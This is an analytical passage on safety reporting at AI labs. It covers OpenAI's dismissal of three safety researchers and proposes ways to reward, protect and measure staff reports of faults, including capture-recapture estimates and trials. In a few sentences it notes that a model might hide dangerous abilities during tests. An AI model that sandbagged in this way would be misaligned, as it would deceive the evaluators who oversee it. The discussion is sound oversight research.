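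On September 12, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to give outside evaluators more access, after Anthropic made a similar promise. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

### Three dismissals

The three were Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. CBS News reported their departure on October 1 in *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A week later they published a letter to the company's safety committees and posted their own accounts online.

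Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said it gave him no details of what he had done wrong and put nothing in writing. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company was still developing its rules for such investigations during this one, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them.

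Balesni had also been involved in the investigation, and was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, this work was coordinated with board members and top executives, and he consulted the managers above him and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organizations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property and calls the stated reason for the dismissals a pretext.

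Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's e-mail. By her account, she had received access for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. The executive's messages appeared in her own inbox with no label to distinguish them from hers. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes and again asked IT to remove her access.

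OpenAI denies that it punished the three researchers for their views. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with their recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". METR declined to comment.

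Press reports add some details that OpenAI left out. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert, and says the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The three deny being the source of an article in The Information, a technology news site, about new model designs, or ever giving confidential information to outsiders.

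The reports about Signal could support either side. OpenAI's policy treats the use of unapproved channels as misconduct. Regulators had also begun to examine the company at about the time of the dismissals, and a company under government investigation has good reason to keep its records. On the other hand, many people use disappearing messages out of habit, and nobody can now read most of these chats. Using disappearing messages might be a reason to discipline someone, but it is weak evidence that they leaked anything.

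### What would settle the dispute

By the end of October, OpenAI had not published which rules it believed each researcher had broken, what information it believed they had shared, or how it had treated other staff who did the same. Its treatment of other staff would be the most revealing. OpenAI's explanation becomes more believable if it regularly dismisses engineers with no connection to safety work for the same lapses, while the researchers' explanation becomes more believable if it usually gives those engineers a warning.

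An employer may have reasons to keep such details private, such as the privacy of the people it dismissed or a possible lawsuit. Balesni has invited the company to write to the three directly with any specific concerns. An independent reviewer could also read the evidence without publishing it, as METR did with the records of the break-in.

The three have little legal protection, whichever side is right. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, wrote on X that California protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that protected sharing information with an outside safety group, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He added that this doesn't make the dismissals right, and reserved judgment until more facts were known.

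The researchers don't mainly present themselves as whistleblowers. Korbak says talking to METR was his job. If so, the question is whether he went beyond what OpenAI had authorized, which depends on how clearly anyone had told him the limits. The letter asks OpenAI for clear rules on dealing with outside safety groups, because staff now have to guess what the company allows. Anthropic has said its staff may share confidential information with METR, so they take less of a risk when they answer an investigator's awkward question.

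If Wang's account is complete, she made a small mistake, reported it within minutes and lost her job over it, which is the reverse of the discount for early confession that Kaplow and Shavell recommend. OpenAI's statement that all three had violated policies more than once suggests that it considers her account incomplete. Her former colleagues can't check whether it is, so the next person who opens the wrong e-mail will have to decide whether to report it after hearing her version and some rumors.

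The researchers argue that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an interest in making that claim, and nobody has published a survey that would test it. But it is plausible whether or not OpenAI acted fairly, because employees respond to the risk they believe they face. In the earlier hypothetical, raising an engineer's estimate of her chance of dismissal from 1% to 5% added $16,000 to the reward she needed. A dismissal that colleagues don't understand could easily change their estimate by that much, while a clearly explained one might change only their estimate of the risk of breaking that particular rule.

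Koch (2026) argues more broadly in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals show the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out and so tends to meet the people whom internal channels have failed. But the argument doesn't depend on the researchers being innocent, because OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the breach, chose the penalty and decided how much to tell the public.

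On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Casar wrote to Altman about the dismissals and asked him to answer 11 sets of questions by November 13. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. Finally, they asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. If that promise covered people who speak to outside groups, it would go further than OpenAI's written policy.

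### Earlier disputes at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's safety staff, lost his job in 2024 after writing a memo that called the company's security inadequate and sharing it with board members. *OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn*, a commentary from that year, reports his claim that OpenAI told him the memo was why it fired him rather than warning him. The main official reason was that he had shared a document with outside researchers six months earlier. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised internally did not lead to his departure.

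Early in 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The same week, a researcher resigned over the company's advertising plans and wrote in The New York Times that she feared they could lead to the manipulation of users.

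Each person dismissed had criticized OpenAI, and the company gave a different reason for firing them. OpenAI may look for excuses to remove critics, but the pattern could also arise without any such intention. Safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most staff do, so they have more chances to break confidentiality rules. Journalists are also more likely to report the dismissal of a critic than that of a quiet engineer who broke the same rule. Three or four cases are too few to tell these explanations apart. An employee deciding whether to report a problem may not wait for better evidence, and could reasonably conclude that a critic at OpenAI should follow the confidentiality rules very carefully.

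### The reports nobody hears about

The number of public disputes at a lab doesn't show how well it handles safety concerns. Suppose staff at one lab raise 500 concerns in a year and managers settle all but three to everyone's satisfaction, while staff at another lab raise 20 and all but three end well. If the remaining three at each lab become public disputes, the two labs will look equally bad in the newspapers, although a concern at the second is 25 times as likely to end in a public dispute. A third lab, where nobody dares to raise concerns, would have no disputes and look better than both.

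OpenAI's many public disputes may therefore partly reflect a staff that is unusually willing to argue. The dismissed researchers themselves wrote that, until that week, employees could raise concerns and disagree openly. They also wrote that 394 OpenAI employees signed the July petition calling for ways to slow development of the most advanced AI. Signing an industry-wide petition with hundreds of colleagues, without accusing anyone in particular, is safer than reporting one's own department head, but that many signatures would be surprising if everyone at the company were afraid to speak up.

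Bad outcomes can also be missing from the record. Balesni, Korbak and Wang had reputations, friends at other organizations and a large audience online. A junior tester whose contract the lab quietly declines to renew may have none of these, and may never learn whether a report was the reason. Some people leave before any conflict. Probably only a small and unusually confident minority explain why in public, as David Robinson did in an essay for The Atlantic and Jacob Coxon did when he gave up his unvested Anthropic shares.

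Anonymous interviews reach some staff who have not resigned or signed their names to a complaint, such as the OpenAI and Anthropic employees who told Axios they were worried about unreleased models. These interviews can show that a fear exists, but not how many colleagues share it or whether the people who feel it have told anyone inside the company. Axios's count of tens of thousands of incidents under review indicates how much the companies were finding once they looked, but not how much of it came from staff and how much from automated monitors.

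From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual anonymized summary of the reports that covered employees make to the state under SB 53. A rise in those reports could mean that staff trust the state more or that they trust their employers less. To tell which, readers would also need to know how many reports employees made inside their companies, but SB 53 doesn't require companies to share those reports with anyone except their own officers and directors.

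## How could a lab combine these instruments and tell whether they work?

Outsiders can't see what share of a lab's safety problems its staff report, so a lab that introduces rewards or protections has to measure the effect itself. Most of the evidence on such schemes comes from hospitals, airlines, factories and software companies. Frontier labs differ from all of these in ways that affect which schemes are likely to work and how hard they are to evaluate.

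### How a lab differs from a hospital or an airline

AI researchers have no definition of a model flaw comparable to the standard for a medication error, whereas a nurse usually knows that ten times the prescribed dose is a mistake. Many researchers look for flaws by red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, but *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the field hasn't agreed on the scope of this work or how to assess it. A lab therefore has to write its own list of what staff should report. The list can be most precise about evaluation failures because staff can check, for example, whether a tool loaded.

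A lab can't judge a reporting scheme by the harm it prevents, because the worst harms may be rare and may come long after the mistake that caused them. Researchers struggled to judge schemes this way even in hospitals, where harm is common. Older industries improved by learning from accidents, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that some AI accidents could be irreversible or global. They add that a model might hide a dangerous ability during a test. Testers also often don't know how to look for failures that appear only in rare situations, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), which compares AI red teaming with older security testing.

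Few people can judge whether a report about a model is right. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), three companies said the staff who handle whistleblowing reports can consult AI experts elsewhere in the company, but only one of the three has such experts on the team itself. The person best qualified to judge a report may therefore be a close colleague of whoever made the mistake.

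Secrecy makes it harder for labs to learn from each other. NASA can alert every airline to a confusing taxiway, but a lab may treat the details of a broken test as confidential, and Brundage and colleagues accept that companies often have legitimate reasons for this. Other labs whose tests have the same fault then have to discover it themselves.

Labs also compete over release dates. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pledges to pause, in some cases by making those pledges depend on what competitors do. An engineer whose report would delay a launch may have to justify falling behind a rival as well as missing her manager's deadline.

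Software now raises many of the alerts at a lab, so the lab should count staff reports separately. Otherwise, it could mistake extra alerts from a better monitor for a sign that staff are more willing to speak up. Staff may also keep quiet about a problem because they assume the monitor has caught it. Their reports matter most where monitors are weak, for example when a test measures the wrong thing, a reviewer dismisses a correct alert, or a manager tells people to skip a check.

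Labs have one advantage over hospitals, which is that they can often rerun a test to find out whether a suspected error mattered, while a doctor can't treat last week's patient again.

### Which instrument suits which problem?

The best way to encourage a report depends largely on who caused the problem.

| Who caused it | Main reason to stay quiet | What should help | What may not help |
|---|---|---|---|
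| The reporter | Fear of punishment or embarrassment | Immunity for prompt reports, a blameless postmortem, credit for the repair | A bounty, which would pay people for their own mistakes |
| A colleague | Reluctance to harm the colleague | Immunity that covers the colleague too | A bounty, if the colleague suffers for the mistake |
| Nobody | Time and trouble | A short form, a quick reply, a modest bounty | Anonymity, which few people would need |
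| A manager, by a decision | Fear of the manager, and doubt that anything will change | A route around the manager, with a written answer | A bounty |

A bounty suits the fault that nobody caused because it only has to cover the engineer's time, worth $2,000 in the earlier example.

That amount is far too small when she has to report her department head and fears losing her job and unvested equity. The lab could offer more, but staff might then suspect anyone who criticized a manager of doing it for the money. A larger payment also wouldn't make the department head act on a report about his own decision.

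She needs someone outside the department who can take the matter to the launch committee. Few companies describe anything like this in their published safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies and gave seven of them 10% or less for arrangements that let someone challenge management's decisions. OpenAI received one of the highest scores, 50%, for its Safety Advisory Group, but OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without the group.

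An engineer who sees an error message often can't tell at first who caused the problem. She may learn only later that she wrote the faulty file, or that a manager approved a shortcut. A lab should therefore have one form for every kind of problem and promise the same protection to everyone who uses it. It can decide whether to pay the reporter once it knows the cause.

### The faulty test under a combined system

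Suppose again that an overnight update removed one of the model's tools, and that the department head had told the team to skip the log check. The engineer sees the errors on Tuesday morning, two days before the launch. She fills in a short form, describing what she saw and which decision it might affect. She doesn't have to give a cause or a solution. Her report goes to the test's owner and to a safety officer outside the department who has no influence over her pay.

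The officer asks an engineer on another team to look at the logs. By the afternoon they have confirmed that the tool failed to load, and the officer tells the launch committee that the score is unreliable. The committee suspends its approval and orders a rerun. The officer lets the engineer know the same day.

The rerun ends on Friday. The lab pays the engineer $2,000, and would have paid the same if the score had not changed. It still counts the launch toward the review period in which the team was ready.

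The officer handles the skipped check separately, because it was a management decision. The postmortem covers why the department head gave the instruction, and the committee takes away his power to give it again. Someone other than the department head writes the engineer's next performance review.

This system still depends on the engineer opening the logs. If she hadn't, the lab would have needed an audit or a random rerun to find the fault. The system also can't make the committee act on a warning. The lab could require the committee to send the board a written explanation whenever it launches despite a warning, but a committee determined to launch could write one and still go ahead.

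### When one instrument undoes another

Now suppose the department has 20 people, and each earns a $5,000 bonus for every quarter without an incident. If the lab counts the faulty test as an incident, the engineer gains the $2,000 bounty but loses her $5,000 bonus. Her 19 colleagues lose $95,000 between them. A $6,000 bounty would cover her loss, but her colleagues would then see her profit from a report that cost them money. Dropping the bonus would be simpler than raising the bounty.

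A bounty can also discourage engineers from helping each other. Without one, an engineer who sees an odd result might post it in the team's chat, where three colleagues work out the cause within an hour. If the lab pays only the first person to submit a complete report, she has a reason to investigate alone before telling anyone. The lab hears about the fault later, and her colleagues may stop sharing their hunches. To prevent this, the lab could date a claim from the first message about the problem and divide the money among everyone who helped.

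More reports also make it harder to reply quickly. Suppose a lab's experts can check 10 reports a week, and a new bounty raises the number submitted from 8 to 15. The backlog grows by 5 a week and reaches 40 after two months. By then, people who report a problem wait about four weeks for an answer and may conclude that nobody is interested. The lab should find more people to check reports before it offers the bounty.

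Blameless postmortems can conflict with penalties for concealment. An engineer who says she noticed an error on Monday and reported it on Wednesday has admitted to a two-day delay. If managers can use this against her, the next person will claim to have noticed the error on the day they reported it. A lab that wants accurate timelines has to tolerate some delays and penalize only people who clearly meant to hide something.

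### Estimating how much staff report

As in Edmondson's hospital units, a lab may get more reports because staff are more open or because there are more problems. To tell which, the lab has to estimate the capture rate, the share of problems that staff report.

A lab can check whether these instruments work by comparing the problems staff report with a second, independent list of problems. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

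Suppose staff report 40 problems in a year. Auditors who haven't seen those reports examine the same year's tests and find 30 problems, 12 of which staff had also reported. Staff therefore caught 12 of the auditors' 30, or 40%. If the auditors' 30 are typical of all the problems, staff caught about 40% of the total as well, which gives

estimated total = staff reports × audit findings / problems on both lists = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

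There were 58 different problems on the two lists (40 + 30 − 12), so the estimate implies that another 42 escaped everyone.

The result is rough because the numbers are small. Allowing only for chance, the true capture rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to a little over half. A lab whose measured rate rose from 40% to 50% the next year couldn't tell whether anything had improved.

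A more serious difficulty is that staff and auditors may find the same easy problems. Suppose the lab had another 60 faults that neither group could find, such as tests that ran smoothly while the model hid what it could do. The two lists would be the same, but the true total would be 160 and the capture rate 25%. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily end up examining what is simplest to inspect instead of what matters most for risk.

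The lab can partly correct for this by estimating each kind of fault separately. Here are the same invented problems divided into two kinds.

| Kind of fault | Staff reported | Auditors found | On both lists | Estimated total | Estimated capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool or program failed | 30 | 15 | 10 | 45 | 67% |
| The test ran but measured the wrong thing | 10 | 15 | 2 | 75 | 13% |
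| Both kinds added together | 40 | 30 | 12 | 120 | 33% |

The estimated total rises from 100 to 120 because both groups were better at finding broken tools than badly designed tests. The table also shows that the lab should concentrate on badly designed tests, since staff reported only about an eighth of them, compared with two thirds of the broken tools. However, the estimate of 75 badly designed tests depends on just two problems that both groups found. It would be 50 if they had shared three, and 150 if they had shared one.

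The estimated capture rate will instead be too low if auditors avoid tests that staff have already reported, because the two lists will then share fewer problems. Auditors should therefore choose tests at random. Auditors and staff also need to define a problem the same way. Otherwise, one broken set-up file could count as one problem on the staff's list and 12 on the auditors'.

An internal audit department could produce the second list. Gomez and colleagues explain that these departments report directly to the board, which gives them some independence from the managers whose work they check. They suggest a lab could combine an internal head of audit with outside specialists, but warn that audits of models are expensive, can delay releases and go out of date quickly. Seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero for internal audit of AI risks, so most labs would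 probably have to build this capacity first.

### Other measures, and how people could game them

A lab can also plant known faults in its tests, much as companies send their own staff fake phishing messages. If it plants 20 and staff report nine, they have caught 45%. Someone outside the testing teams has to keep a list of the planted faults and remove each one before anyone relies on that test's score. The lab should tell staff in advance that it does this, pay the usual bounty for reporting a planted fault, and never tell managers who missed one. Planted faults mostly imitate problems that nobody caused, so they don't show whether an engineer would admit her own mistake or challenge her department head. They can also lead staff to ignore a real fault because they assume it was planted.

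The time between noticing a problem and reporting it shows whether people hesitate. If a launch is two days away, a report made within two hours is useful, but one made two weeks later comes too late. This measure leaves out every problem that nobody reported, so a lab where staff report only one fault in ten could still have a short average delay.

A lab can easily calculate the share of reports that get an answer, which helps to show whether reporting is futile. It should count only answers that tell the reporter what the lab decided. It should also track how many confirmed faults it has repaired, because it can answer a report without repairing the fault.

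To find out whether reporting harms careers, a lab can compare reporters' later ratings, pay and promotions with those of colleagues who had the same grade, job and earlier ratings. The comparison should include people who have left. Suppose 40 people reported problems and six were promoted over the next two years, compared with a quarter of similar colleagues. At that rate, ten of the reporters should have been promoted. Chance alone would produce six or fewer about one time in ten, so the lab would have a reason to look further but no proof of retaliation. Equal promotion rates wouldn't rule out retaliation either, because people who find faults may be better engineers than their colleagues and deserve more promotions.

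| Measure | How people could game it | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | File trivial reports or split one fault into several | Have reviewers group reports by cause and grade their severity |
| Capture rate from two lists | Show auditors the staff's reports, so the lists share more problems | Keep the reports from auditors until they finish |
| Planted faults reported | Choose obvious faults, or warn teams when to look | Have outsiders choose the faults and the dates |
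| Time from noticing to reporting | Claim to have noticed later | Compare a sample with the access logs, without punishing honest delays |
| Share of reports answered | Send an automatic reply | Ask reporters whether they learned the outcome |
| Reporters' ratings and promotions | Give good ratings but smaller share grants or worse projects | Include pay, project assignments and departures |

The first check on auditors is particularly important because even a small leak can greatly change the result. If the auditors in the example had seen the staff's reports and the two lists shared 20 problems instead of 12, the estimated total would fall to 60 and the capture rate would rise to 67%. An executive whose bonus depended on the capture rate would have a reason to allow such a leak, so a lab should use these measures to improve its system and avoid tying anyone's pay to them.

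### Trying a scheme team by team

A lab could learn more from an experiment than from any of these measures alone. Suppose it has 25 teams and wants to test a bounty with a guaranteed reply within two days. It randomly divides the teams into five groups of five. No team has the scheme in the first month, then one group joins at the start of each of the next five months, so every team has it by the sixth month. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial.

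The lab can then compare teams that have the scheme with teams still waiting for it, using reports from the same month because a scandal or a big launch could change reporting across the whole company. Every team eventually gets the scheme, which makes the trial easier to defend to staff. The lab should randomize whole teams instead of individuals, since an engineer with a bounty and a colleague without one would be reading the same logs.

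A lab should choose its main outcome before it starts. One good choice is the number of useful reports, as judged by reviewers who don't know which teams had the scheme. The lab could also track planted faults, the time people take to report, false alarms and the hours experts spend checking. Recording each team's earlier performance would help it avoid the mistake of HCL, which compared simple averages and abandoned a reward that had worked.

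Useful reports are probably too rare for the trial to show clearly whether the scheme works. Suppose each team normally files two useful reports every five months. The six-month trial includes 75 team-months with the scheme and 75 without. The lab would expect 30 useful reports without the scheme and, if the scheme raises reporting by half, 45 with it. Random variation is large with such small numbers, so even if the scheme worked this well, the lab would have only about a 40% chance of getting a result that luck couldn't easily explain.

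To raise that chance to 80%, the lab would need about 16 months with the same balance of team-months. At one major release every 110 days, it might release four models in that time, and the tests could change completely. Differences between teams and changes over time would make the trial longer still. Labs could pool their results, but they would have to agree on what counts as a useful report and share figures they now keep secret.

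Planted faults partly solve this problem because the lab decides how many there are. If it plants two per team each month for six months, there will be 150 with the scheme and 150 without. If the scheme raised the share that staff report from 30% to 45%, the rise would show up clearly in almost four trials out of five, provided results within each team aren't too strongly correlated. But planting 300 faults would take a lot of staff time.

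Teams still waiting for the bounty might also hold their reports until it reaches them. The lab can prevent this by promising to pay each team, once it joins, for reports it made while waiting.

Some protections shouldn't be part of a trial, because a lab can't reasonably tell half its engineers that managers may still punish them for reporting. From the first day, the lab should give everyone immunity and a way to report without going through their manager. It should use the trial to test rewards, reminders and different kinds of reply.

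### How outsiders propose to assess safety culture

Auditors can ask staff about matters that a policy document doesn't cover. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit for AI companies. At the second, auditors would spend months at a company and interview staff in several departments about how they make decisions in practice. They could also examine past incidents. Such an audit might cost $1 million or more. Only the third level includes a full assessment of safety culture, and they thought that level might become feasible in early 2027 if companies and others invested soon. Because culture changes slowly, they suggest reviewing it once or twice a year.

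The International Atomic Energy Agency assesses safety culture at nuclear facilities by visiting them and reviewing their documents and procedures. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for an AI treaty, reports that researchers want similar audits to be common practice at AI developers.

A lab could adapt a survey from aviation. The Flight Safety Foundation describes one by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, with about 55 questions answered on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The questions cover up to 11 topics, including just culture and reporting, and operational staff such as air traffic controllers have a separate section. A lab could compare its testers' answers with its managers' answers. If managers think everyone feels free to speak and testers disagree, that gap is more useful than the average score. The survey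 is anonymous but records each person's role, so a lab would again have to combine the results of small teams.

The EU's voluntary code of practice, which AI companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, encourages surveys of this kind. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the code expects companies to foster a healthy risk culture, for example by letting staff challenge decisions. The code's suggested signs of such a culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that staff actually use. METR's template for AI developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), also has a section on risk culture. The European Commission was due to begin enforcing the rules underlying the code on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*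 (2025). But once a company can use its survey to satisfy a regulator, managers have a reason to want favorable answers.

Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, 90% for commitments that help staff speak up, but caution that companies may not do what they promise. The Future of Life Institute also considers companies' track records, but acknowledges that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture. Its reviewers disagreed about how to treat companies with no reported whistleblowers. Some thought there was little to evaluate, while others noted that no retaliation had been reported either.

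The institute found that even the leading companies scored at or near zero on standards for investigating reports and for quality assurance (checking that the reporting system works). A lab could start to address this by publishing an estimated capture rate and its method. But the first lab to announce that its staff report only, say, 40% of problems would look worse than competitors that announce nothing, so auditors or regulators would probably have to ask every lab for the figure at the same time.
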